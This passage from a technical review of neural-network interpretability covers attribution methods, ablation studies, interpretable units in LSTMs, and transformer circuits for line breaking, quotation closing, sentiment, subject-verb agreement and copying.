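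The faster learning could instead occur because predictable fillers produce small errors, which interfere less with the error signal from the closing symbol. The interdependence results are better evidence for scaffolding, but they rely on the decomposition dividing credit correctly. Saphra and Lopez report that its parts add up to the network's output with an error below 0.001%, but they point out that this does not check whether the total is split correctly between the phrase and interactions. Their filler phrases were also random sequences to memorize, unlike the grammatical phrases of natural language.

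### Influence paths

Lu and colleagues traced subject-verb agreement through the LSTM's internal parts. They started with the midpoint between the input vectors for *boy* and *boys*, which they treated as a noun with no number. They then moved gradually to the vector for the real subject, measuring how the change affected the score of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one.

By the chain rule of calculus, this effect is the sum of the influences of all the routes from the subject to the verb. The influence of a route is the product of the derivatives along it. If one route has derivatives of 0.5 and 0.8 and another has 0.2 and −0.5, they contribute 0.4 and −0.1, for a total of 0.3. Unlike relevance propagation, the calculation also includes routes through the gates.

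One route consistently had the largest positive influence. It enters the first layer through the candidate value, passes to the second layer's candidate value, and then stays in that layer's cell state until the verb. When a noun came between subject and verb, there were 6,946 routes, and this one carried 10% of the positive influence for singular subjects and 5% for plural ones, compared with about 0.01% if every route had an equal share.

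When Lu and colleagues divided the cell-state part of this route among its 650 units, the same two units stood out as in the ablation study. The accounts differ on what these units do:

| Question | Ablation | Influence paths |
|---|---|---|
| Which units matter most? | 776 and 988 | 776 and 988 |
| When does each matter? | For one grammatical number | For both |
| Do they matter when the verb directly follows the subject? | The network can do without either | They are the most influential units |
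| How does another noun interfere? | Probably through short-range units | Along the same main route as the subject |

Much of the disagreement arises because units 776 and 988 can contribute to a prediction without being necessary for it, since the short-range units can substitute for them in easy sentences. But Lu and colleagues also say that units 776 and 988 are the only important ones in such sentences. This is hard to reconcile with the drop in accuracy when the ablation study removed the ten short-range units together.

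The results for intervening nouns differ more substantially from the idealized account of the number units, in which a closed input gate keeps the second noun out of the cell. Lu and colleagues found that some influence from that noun still enters, and that it lowers the score of the correct verb when the nouns differ in number. This is probably because the real gates close only partly.

The influence-path method follows changes in a noun's number. A unit that tracks the main clause should respond in much the same way to *boy* and *boys*, so the method does not test whether unit 1150 controls those gates.

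Lu and colleagues checked their account by intervening on the LSTM. They held selected gates and candidate values at their averages and measured accuracy on sentences with two nouns:

| Parts left to vary normally | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 87% |
| All except the intervening noun's route | 93% |
| Only the subject's route | 70% |
| All except the subject's route | 51% |

Blocking the subject's route reduced accuracy to chance, which is strong evidence that the network depends on the candidate values along it. Keeping only that route recovered about half of the network's advantage over guessing, so other parts of the network also contribute. The test is less specific than the labels suggest, because fixing a candidate value blocks every route that passes through it.

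### Checking whether attributions are faithful

An attribution is faithful if it correctly describes how the network produced its output. This is difficult to check when nobody knows how the network works. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) assumes that a network gets agreement right by using the subject, and judges methods by whether they identify it. Hao's agreement study does the reverse, using the method to judge whether the network identifies the subject. Neither approach can distinguish a faulty method from a network that uses an unexpected strategy.

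*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) avoided this problem by setting the weights of LSTMs by hand. One network has a single cell that adds a fixed amount for each *a* and subtracts it for each *b*, so the cell is at zero after *aabb*. Relevance propagation divides relevance in proportion to stored values. If another *b* follows, it therefore assigns all the relevance to that *b* and none to the first four letters, although each of them changed the count.

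Hao also built two networks that detect the same pairs of letters, one with counters and one that simulates a finite-state machine. Their outputs are always the same, but the attribution methods produced very different scores for them. To test the scores, Hao deleted the highest-scoring letters until no pair remained. The best possible method would delete 42.7% of a string on average, and random deletion removed 96.1%. Relevance propagation deleted 64.3% for the counter network and 96.0% for the finite-state network. Integrated gradients deleted 47.5% for the counter network, close to the best possible result, but was also near chance for the finite-state network. Hao did not test contextual decomposition or influence paths.

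The problem with zeros matters for the number units, whose near-zero values also complicate ablation. Relevance propagation would give a unit near zero almost no credit, even if that value helped the network choose the verb. Agreement between relevance propagation and ablation would therefore be weak evidence about what the unit does. Influence paths can detect such a unit because they measure the effect of changing its value.

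The methods also seem to give conflicting results about the default number. Lu and colleagues suggest that the main route carries a smaller share of influence for plural subjects because the plural, not the singular, is the default. But influence paths measure only the effect of changing the subject's number, and a default does not depend on the subject. The decomposition of the offsets is therefore more direct evidence, though it is sensitive to the ordering.

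Researchers have since adapted all three approaches to transformers. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) extends contextual decomposition from words to internal components. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) uses a greedy search because large models have too many paths to examine individually. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses relevance propagation to estimate the effect of replacing an internal activation, then compares the estimates with the measured effects. This comparison tests faithfulness more directly than judging whether highlighted words look reasonable.

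## How rare interpretable units are, and whether networks need them

### Counting interpretable units

Units 776, 988 and 1150 and the ten short-range number units are 13 of the 1,300 units in their LSTM, or 1%. The researchers were looking only for units involved in agreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how common interpretable units are. To estimate that, someone would have to examine every unit, or a random sample, with a criterion chosen in advance.

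Few studies of recurrent language models come close to that. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez checked all 256 units of their character model and found about 40 (16%) that seemed meaningful. An informal estimate for character-level LSTMs is about 5%, but it has no stated criterion. The figures may differ because of the models or because one judge was stricter.

Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, studied word-level LSTMs with only 64 units. Some units responded mainly to determiners, pronouns, prepositions or auxiliary verbs. One responded to determiners even when the sentence's words were shuffled. Another was active for prepositions that introduce a noun phrase but not for those that belong to the verb, like *up* in *ratchet up tensions*. The researchers note that not all units had an interpretable pattern, but they don't say how many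 did.

They also trained a 64-unit LSTM to classify sentiment and inspected each hidden unit. None responded strongly to function words, and the units seemed to follow only the sentiment of words. The share of interpretable units therefore depends on what the network was trained to do and on which properties the researcher looks for.

Counts of interpretable units can also be too high or too low. Sajjad and colleagues explain that researchers often shortlist units before plotting them, for example by choosing those with unusually high or low variance, so the share of interpretable units on the shortlist may not hold for the whole network. A unit may also look meaningless because it tracks a feature that never occurs in the chosen text.

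### The best of many units

Searching a large network for the unit that best matches a property makes the match look stronger than it is. This is a form of selection bias. Suppose a network has 4,096 units that are unrelated to a property and to each other, and a researcher labels 200 tokens for that property. The correlation between any one unit and the labels averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{199}$, or 0.07. But the strongest of the 4,096 correlations, ignoring sign, will typically be about 3.8 standard deviations from zero:

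$$3.8 \times 0.07 \approx 0.27$$

If a researcher tries 100 unrelated properties and reports only the best match, chance alone produces a correlation of about 0.33. More data reduces the problem. With 20,000 tokens and one property, the highest correlation expected by chance is about 0.03.

The calculation assumes that the tokens are independent, but in running text they rarely are, because a quotation lasts for many words and many units change slowly. If 200 neighboring tokens carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, the best correlation expected by chance is above 0.7. So 200 tokens from one passage are much weaker evidence than 200 from different passages.

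Chance can't explain the best-known units. OpenAI's sentiment unit classified 92% of IMDB test reviews correctly, and searching through units unrelated to sentiment would not turn up one that accurate. Selection bias is a more serious concern for units that researchers found by looking through a few colored plots.

The simplest safeguard is to choose the unit on one text and measure it on another, where a match due to chance should disappear. A misleading match can still pass this test. For example, a unit that tracks *I* and *you* will look like a quotation unit on new text too, because those words are common in quotations.

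Another check is to apply the same procedure to random units or directions and see how large an effect appears by chance. Lakretz and colleagues did this by comparing their ablations with ablations of 1,000 random groups of units.

Researchers can test whether a finding is general by training the network several times. The basic number mechanism appeared in 19 of 20 Italian LSTMs. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five random starting points and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons were consistently active on the same inputs across models. These neurons usually had clear interpretations. A unit that appears in only one training run may still be real, but researchers can't expect to find it in the next network.

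### Class-selective units in image networks

An interpretable unit can be genuine and still contribute little to the network's output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in image classifiers. They scored each unit by how strongly it favored one class of image:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

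Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's loss increased. In a network that recognized handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, selective units were also no more important than others.

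Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units may be unnecessary or even harmful, and that studying them may be misleading. They also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. Their result is therefore limited evidence about language models, where being inside a quotation is a feature of the context rather than the output the network has to predict.

In the main reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured the loss of accuracy on each class separately. Their network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, a 23-point drop on one lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

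More than half the units in the bed unit's layer showed this pattern. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it did more damage to the class it affected most. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2019 study, describes a similar imbalance in another image network, where removing 10% or 25% of the filters in a layer hurt some classes far more than others and improved a few.

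The largest drop among 365 classes is chosen for being the largest, so some of it could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues addressed this by rotating the layer's activations at random and ablating the resulting directions in the same way. These directions did less damage to their worst-affected classes than real units did. The researchers also used the properties of units in three trained networks to predict which class each unit in two other networks would affect most. The predictions were right about 39% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random guessing.

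The same averaging can hide the effect of a unit in a language model. Suppose closing quotation marks make up 0.5% of the characters in a novel, and ablating a quotation unit raises the loss on each of them by 2. The average loss rises by only 0.01, although the network has become much worse at closing quotations. To find out whether such a unit matters, researchers have to measure the loss on the predictions it is supposed to affect.

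In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) raised a different objection to ablation. Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit, so it can't show whether the network needed to develop such a unit. They therefore added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalized selectivity in all units.

Penalizing selectivity raised one network's test accuracy by over two percentage points. In another, the penalty cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. The penalty also reduced selectivity along the combinations of units chosen to maximize it, so it did not merely move selectivity from single units to combinations.

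This is strong evidence that image classifiers can do without highly class-selective units. But *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that such units are important for learning in the first few passes through the data.

### Specialized units in text networks

LSTMs trained to predict labels show much the same pattern as the place classifier. Xin, Lin and Yu (2019), in *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, measured how sensitive each unit was to each label and found that some units specialized in a few labels. Removing an arbitrary unit had little effect on overall accuracy, but removing specialized units significantly lowered accuracy on their labels. The researchers could predict which labels would lose accuracy, and this is better evidence than an explanation given after the ablation.

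These units specialize in labels given in the training data. A language model is not given labels for quotations or subjects, so the result does not show that its interpretable units matter in the same way. The best evidence on whether they do is still the ablation of the number units.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, give an example of a network that depends on something it did not need to learn to use. They trained small feed-forward networks on tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, representing words with 50-dimensional vectors from GloVe, a standard set. They set each dimension to zero in turn and measured the relative change in loss. Dimension 31 dominated almost every task.

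When they removed that dimension and retrained the networks, dimension 26 became dominant instead. When they removed both and retrained again, the networks used most of the remaining dimensions and performed just as well. Ablation had correctly identified the dimension that the original networks relied on, but retrained networks could learn the tasks equally well without it. LSTMs may likewise be able to learn agreement without units like 776 and 988. Training an LSTM with a penalty on single units that follow grammatical number would test this.

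Li and colleagues also erased hidden units in the feed-forward networks. Importance was spread more evenly across units in the higher layers, so the networks' final decisions depended less on any one unit. In LSTMs, they erased words rather than units. Removing *wonderful* from film reviews raised the loss by 3.3 times its original value in an LSTM and by 0.7 times in a simple recurrent network. They suggest that gates help the LSTM focus on words that express sentiment. But the LSTM was also more accurate, and a relative score grows when the original loss is small, so the way they calculated the score could explain part of the difference.

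### Why LSTM units might be meaningful

In a purely linear network, single units have no special status. A researcher could rotate the whole hidden state and adjust the weights to match, and the network would make exactly the same predictions from units with completely different activity. This does not work in an LSTM, because its gates multiply each coordinate of the cell state separately.

For example, suppose two units both hold 1, and their forget gates are 1 and 0. The cell state goes from (1, 1) to (1, 0). Now describe the same states by their normalized sum and difference, which amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees:

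| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum ÷ √2 | Difference ÷ √2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| After | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The difference changes from 0 to 0.71. A forget gate acting on the difference alone could not do this, because any multiple of 0 is 0, so the rotated network would need a different kind of update. If both gates had been 0.9, the sum and the difference would each have shrunk by 10%, and the update would have kept the same form after the rotation. Units are therefore special to the extent that their gates behave differently from one another.

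Simple algebra shows that the only rotations that work for every combination of gate values are those that renumber the units or reverse their signs.

Units in the same trained network also seem to forget at different rates. Karpathy and colleagues found that some forget gates were almost always above 0.9 while others were not.

It is still a conjecture that these differences cause training to give properties their own units. Radford and colleagues and Lakretz and colleagues both suggested this without testing it directly. The squashing function in Elman's networks also acts on each unit separately, which already made the axes special, but Elman still found single units hard to interpret. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), the evidence that neurons in general are privileged in this way is mostly indirect.

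### Sequences stored in layers

Some recurrent networks store information in a form that no single unit or direction can isolate. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine symbols, chosen at random from 30, and then repeat them. Even the smallest network, with 48 units, repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly.

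The researchers first assumed that each position in the sequence had its own set of directions in the hidden state. They searched for those directions, replaced the part of the hidden state along one position's directions with the corresponding part from another sequence, and checked whether the network's output changed at that position. They also ran this test on pairs of neighboring symbols. Both versions worked in large networks and failed in small ones.

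Csordás and colleagues then noticed that the small networks gradually closed all their gates together as they read, so each new symbol entered the hidden state at a smaller scale than the one before. They call this an onion representation, because the network has to remove the outer layer to reach the next one.

A single number is enough to show how it works. Let the symbol A be 1 and B be −1, and multiply successive symbols by 1, 1/3 and 1/9. The sequence ABB becomes

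$$1 - \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 0.56$$

The result is positive, so the first symbol is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.44, so the second is B. Adding back 1/3 leaves −0.11, so the third is also B. Adding 2/3 to the stored number would change the second symbol to A. The LSTM unit that recorded whether each of three nested subjects was singular or plural also used different scales, with the latest subject at the largest.

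The real networks represent each symbol with a direction rather than a sign. The direction is the same at every position, and only the scale changes. Csordás and colleagues tested this by adding the difference between two learned symbol vectors, scaled for the chosen position. The table gives the share of interventions that produced the right output.

| What the intervention assumes | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units | 512 units | 1,024 units |
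|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for each position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Directions for each pair of neighbors | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| A scale for each position | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The researchers suggest that small networks use scales because they have too few dimensions to easily separate every combination of position and symbol. Nine positions and 30 symbols make 270 combinations to separate in 64 dimensions, while the onion method needs only 30 directions. Even non-linear probes failed on the 64-unit networks when they decoded the whole sequence from the hidden state at once. Only probes that recovered one symbol at a time and used it to find the next succeeded.

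A researcher who plotted the units of such a network would probably find nothing interpretable and might conclude that the network had not stored the sequence in an orderly way. The 1,024-unit network fits the gating argument much better. Its gates closed sharply at different times, freezing separate groups of units at different positions.

It is unclear how far this applies to language. The onion method suits a task in which the network recovers symbols in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues point out that it would not let a network look up an arbitrary item. They expect other gated networks, such as LSTMs, to benefit from the method, but tested only GRUs.

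### When a causal test is too flexible

Onion representations are a reason to look for codes other than units and directions, but a method that can find any kind of code may also find one that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues studied interchange interventions, the kind of test Csordás and colleagues used for directions. A researcher chooses an algorithm the network might be using, learns a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and swaps the value of one variable between two inputs. If the network's output changes as the algorithm's would, this counts as evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

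Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, it can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They also found such maps in practice. On a task that requires completing a sentence with the right person's name, their interventions were 100% successful in language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so the success came from the map, much as a large probe can memorize labels that a network does not represent.

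Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this problem, but it would also rule out onion representations. The onion intervention is a compromise that allows only one vector per symbol and a simple rule for the scale. It is restrictive enough that it can fail. Its success rate in the 64-unit networks was only 21% when the researchers fixed the main scaling parameters instead of learning them. It also did much worse on small networks that did not receive their own output as input and stored positions along separate directions. But it succeeded in the large GRUs too, where the directional tests worked as well or better, so it can't always determine which form of storage a network uses.

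## The same behaviours in transformers

Transformers also break lines, close quotations, track sentiment and match verbs to subjects. They retrieve earlier information differently from LSTMs, which probably explains many of the differences in what researchers find inside the two kinds of model.

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token. This vector, called the residual stream, passes through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, or MLP, adds a contribution that depends only on the current token's vector. In a transformer, "neuron" usually means a hidden unit of an MLP.

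An attention head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that token's value. If a subject is 30 tokens back, a head can retrieve its grammatical number in one step, so no unit has to carry it across the tokens in between.

The residual stream has no preferred coordinates, because layers read from it and write to it through learned matrices. Apart from details of normalization, rotating the whole stream and adjusting those matrices to match would leave the predictions unchanged, which is not true of an LSTM's cell state. MLP neurons are more like LSTM units in this respect, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

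### Counting characters in a line

In Karpathy and colleagues' LSTM, one cell's value fell steadily until the newline. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied the same behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted most line breaks correctly. To do this, it has to add up the lengths of the tokens, infer the width from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits.

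The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to find features in the model. Ten features tracked the number of characters since the last newline. Their active ranges overlapped, with one running from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and were wider at higher counts. The average states for the 150 possible counts formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance.

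A linear probe also predicted the count, explaining 98.5% of its variance. From this result alone, a researcher could have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line, much as a single cell would.

Removing the dimensions that contain the curve had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a newline. In one prompt, the line was 42 characters long and the next word did not fit. Replacing the part of the state that represents 42 with the average for another character count could change whether the model broke the line. The model therefore uses this representation, mainly for line breaks.

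An attention head can compare the count with the line width more easily if both are positions on a curve. If they were positions on straight lines, the head would in effect multiply them, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking near the end of the line. On a circle, the head can rotate one position so that the two match when they are a chosen distance apart.

For example, suppose each character corresponds to 2 degrees and the head should respond when 5 characters remain. If $r$ characters remain, the match is $\cos(2^\circ \times (r-5))$. This peak is very broad, but a second circle with 10 degrees per character makes it sharper:

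| Characters remaining | 2° circle | 10° circle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | −0.17 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 0.77 | −0.94 | −0.09 |
| 41 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The second circle also creates an unwanted peak at 41. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ripples in the real representation. They show that fitting many distinguishable counts into a few dimensions naturally produces ripples, and that the softmax in attention limits the harm.

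The real model uses several such heads, each tuned to a different distance from the end of the line. A single head would give similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the heads' combined outputs differ between the two cases.

The character count also comes from many heads. Each head estimates it from the number of tokens since the newline, at about four characters per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Eleven heads in the first two layers together predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.97.

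The researchers used this account to find a way to mislead the model. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string *@@*, a delimiter in records of code changes. Inserting it into ordinary prose, without changing the line length, drew attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

The contrast with the LSTM comes partly from the task. The lines of *War and Peace* had roughly the same width, and the LSTM read one character at a time, so a cell could count down from a fixed value. But a transformer can develop an ordered representation of the count even when the width doesn't vary. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, found one in a small transformer trained on lines of one fixed width. Ablating it had no effect early in training but did increasing damage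 as the representation formed.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same representation in open models, using text wrapped at 150 characters. The table gives results for five models. Probe $R^2$ is the share of variance in the count that a linear probe explained at the best layer.

| Model | Correct newlines | Probe $R^2$ | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% across sizes | 0.363 | 6 |
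| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |

The largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, so T-Tech suggests that exposure to formatted text matters more than size. The probe scores do not closely follow performance. For example, Pythia-160m had a slightly higher score than Pythia-410m but predicted far fewer newlines. Most of the models had a smooth curve like Claude's, though in later layers. These results are correlational, and because they come from a single width, they cannot show whether the models compare the count with different widths as Claude does.

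### Closing quotes and brackets

The clearest transformer circuits for quotes and brackets come from models that OpenAI trained to be easy to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small transformers trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task with everything else held at its average value.

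One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key to find the opening mark and the second neuron's as a value to copy the mark's type.

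Unlike the LSTM's quotation cell, no part of this circuit has to stay active throughout the string. But the LSTM had to track whether it was inside a quotation, whereas the transformer only had to choose between two closing marks. The transformer's opening marks also came in tokens that included a parenthesis, such as *("*, so it could identify them as opening marks without keeping track of earlier ones.

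Another task was to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an opening-bracket signal over the whole context, and another head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting. Unlike an LSTM counter's value, this average depends on the length of the list. In a list of 10 tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2. In a list of 40 tokens, two give only 0.05, so a long nested list can have a lower average than a short flat one and be mistaken for flat.

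Gao and colleagues confirmed that long nested lists made the model predict too few brackets. Such lists caused the same error in ordinary transformers of similar ability. This suggests that those models use a similar method, although different methods could fail on the same inputs.

An ordinary transformer also provides some direct evidence. The researchers trained a sparse model alongside it, together with maps between the two models' internal states. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried that change over to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark.

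It is still unclear how much of this interpretability extends to ordinary models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable role, compared with almost none in ordinary ones. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

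### Sentiment as a direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-2 and Pythia models represent sentiment mostly along one direction in the residual stream. They used five methods to find it, including a linear classifier and the difference between average states for positive and negative adjectives. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the directions had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. Each direction was spread across many coordinates, as expected in a space with no preferred coordinates.

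The researchers then removed this direction from Pythia-2.8b at every token and layer while it classified sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Accuracy on the sentences it had originally classified correctly fell from 100% to 62%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. The studies of OpenAI's sentiment neuron lacked this kind of test, which changes the language model itself rather than a classifier's inputs.

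Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%. The model therefore stores some of a phrase's sentiment at the comma that follows it, where later tokens can retrieve it. In short stories about people's likes and dislikes, this kind of summary became more important when the stories contained more irrelevant text. With 22 extra tokens, changing the full stops after the key phrases had 15% more effect than changing the phrases themselves. The LSTM classifiers instead updated a running total of sentiment at every word.

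One of the five methods chooses the direction that most effectively changes the model's answer, which can produce false positives. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) cites a counterexample by Makelov and others. In it, unit $u$ is 1 for positive text and −1 for negative text but has no effect on the output, while unit $v$ affects the output but is always 0. On positive text, the state is (1, 0). Replacing its component along the diagonal direction with the component from negative text changes the state to (0, −1). The output changes, but only because the intervention activated $v$, which the network does not normally use.

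Tigges and colleagues acknowledge this risk. On pairs of Treebank phrases, swapping the component along the optimized direction reversed 53.5% of Pythia-1.4b's answers. The directions from the other four methods reversed 12% to 17%, and a random direction reversed 0.6%. The simpler directions are therefore good evidence that the model uses this kind of sentiment information, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that predicting sentiment, steering it and explaining the model's own decision are separate claims that need different tests.

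### Subject-verb agreement

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used sparse autoencoders to study subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They estimated how much each feature affected the choice of verb, then kept the most important features and fixed the rest at their average values. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

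The proposed transformer circuit for sentences with a relative clause after the subject has two pathways. One detects the subject's number and raises the probability of matching verb forms in general. The other uses features that respond to phrase and clause boundaries to move information about the subject's number to the end of the relative clause. The LSTM's number units and syntax unit divided the task in a similar way. But the transformer circuit explained only 21% of the model's performance, so it leaves out much of the mechanism.

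The comparison with neurons also depends on what counts as a neuron and on the attribution method. Marks and colleagues included coordinates of the residual stream, which individually have no special status. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found more faithful neuron circuits with relevance propagation than with the kind of gradient method that Marks and colleagues used.

Yao and colleagues used relevance propagation to search only the MLP neurons of Pythia-1b and found that 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the subject-verb agreement signal. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and eight just before the verb. The attention head connects them, and almost all of its effect on agreement depends on one of its 256 output dimensions.

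The researchers tested this circuit by replacing its activations with those from a sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number. This shifted the model's preference between verb forms 83% as much as changing the subject itself did. Fixing the circuit's activations at their average values removed 78% of the preference. The researchers selected some of the neurons by hand. The circuit also leaves out weaker routes and the first MLP layer, which may construct the number signal.

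The circuit also changed during training. The model learned agreement within the first 2% of training steps, at first using a larger set of neurons and two other attention heads. The head used in the finished model became the most important one only later, although accuracy barely changed. A circuit found in a finished model may therefore differ from the one that first produced the behaviour.

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) found that transformers that fill in masked words use fewer neurons for subject-verb agreement than transformers that predict the next word. Transformers have also made agreement errors on nested sentences, even though they can look back at the subject.

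### Copying earlier text

Karpathy and colleagues' LSTM often failed to predict the letters of a name even when the name had just appeared. A transformer can solve this problem with *induction heads*, described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again.

In the usual mechanism, a head in an earlier layer marks each token with the token before it. The induction head then attends to a position marked with the current token and copies the token at that position. Suppose the tokenizer splits *Kutuzov* into *Kut* and *uzov*. When *Kut* appears for the second time, the induction head attends to the earlier *uzov*, because *Kut* came before it, and predicts *uzov*. This works even for a name that wasn't in the training data.

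A transformer keeps a vector for every earlier token in its context, so it can search for a name when the name is needed. An LSTM would have to store the name in advance, in case it appeared again.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models depend on induction heads to predict artificial sequences. Setting the output of all these heads to zero reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters remained above chance but did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

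Induction heads take time to form during training. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a simplified transformer and found that this time grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would make it about four times as long.

### Small groups of neurons

Single neurons can still be informative in transformers. Gurnee and colleagues studied GPT-2 neurons that recur across training runs and found some that turn attention heads off, some that change the model's confidence, and some that raise or lower the probability of a particular set of tokens. These neurons affect the model's own processing and output, whereas most of the LSTM units that researchers studied tracked something in the text.

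In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for small groups of neurons without choosing behaviours in advance. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, recorded which MLP neurons most influenced each prediction, and grouped neurons that often appeared together. They then tested the groups on new prompts. The table gives four examples related to behaviours found in LSTMs.

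| Role of the group | Neurons | End of prompt | Top prediction before | After removing the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose *is* or *are* after *there* | 9 | *so that there* | *are* | *is* |
| Detect plural *-s* | 9 | *some NGOs* | *are* | *leaders* |
| Close parentheses | 32 | *class Solution(object* | *):* | *:* |
| Copy a name from earlier text | 7 | *should check the* | *Delta* | *location* |

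Their most detailed example is a group of six neurons that makes words beginning with a vowel more likely after *an*. They measured changes in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. They also removed all 86,016 MLP neurons in the same six layers except these six and four others, which rank among the most influential neurons on more than 20% of prompts. The median was then 0.053.

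On prompts where the group passed these tests, removing any one of the six neurons made almost no difference, because the others could compensate. An experiment that ablated neurons one at a time would have missed the group. The copying group was less redundant, and removing a single neuron from it severely disrupted its predictions.

The groups passed the tests on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Even on those prompts, a group may explain only one layer's contribution, so the groups may fully explain fewer than 10.3% of predictions. The method also examines only the last token of each prompt, so it can miss groups that work across several positions.

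### Sparse autoencoders for recurrent models

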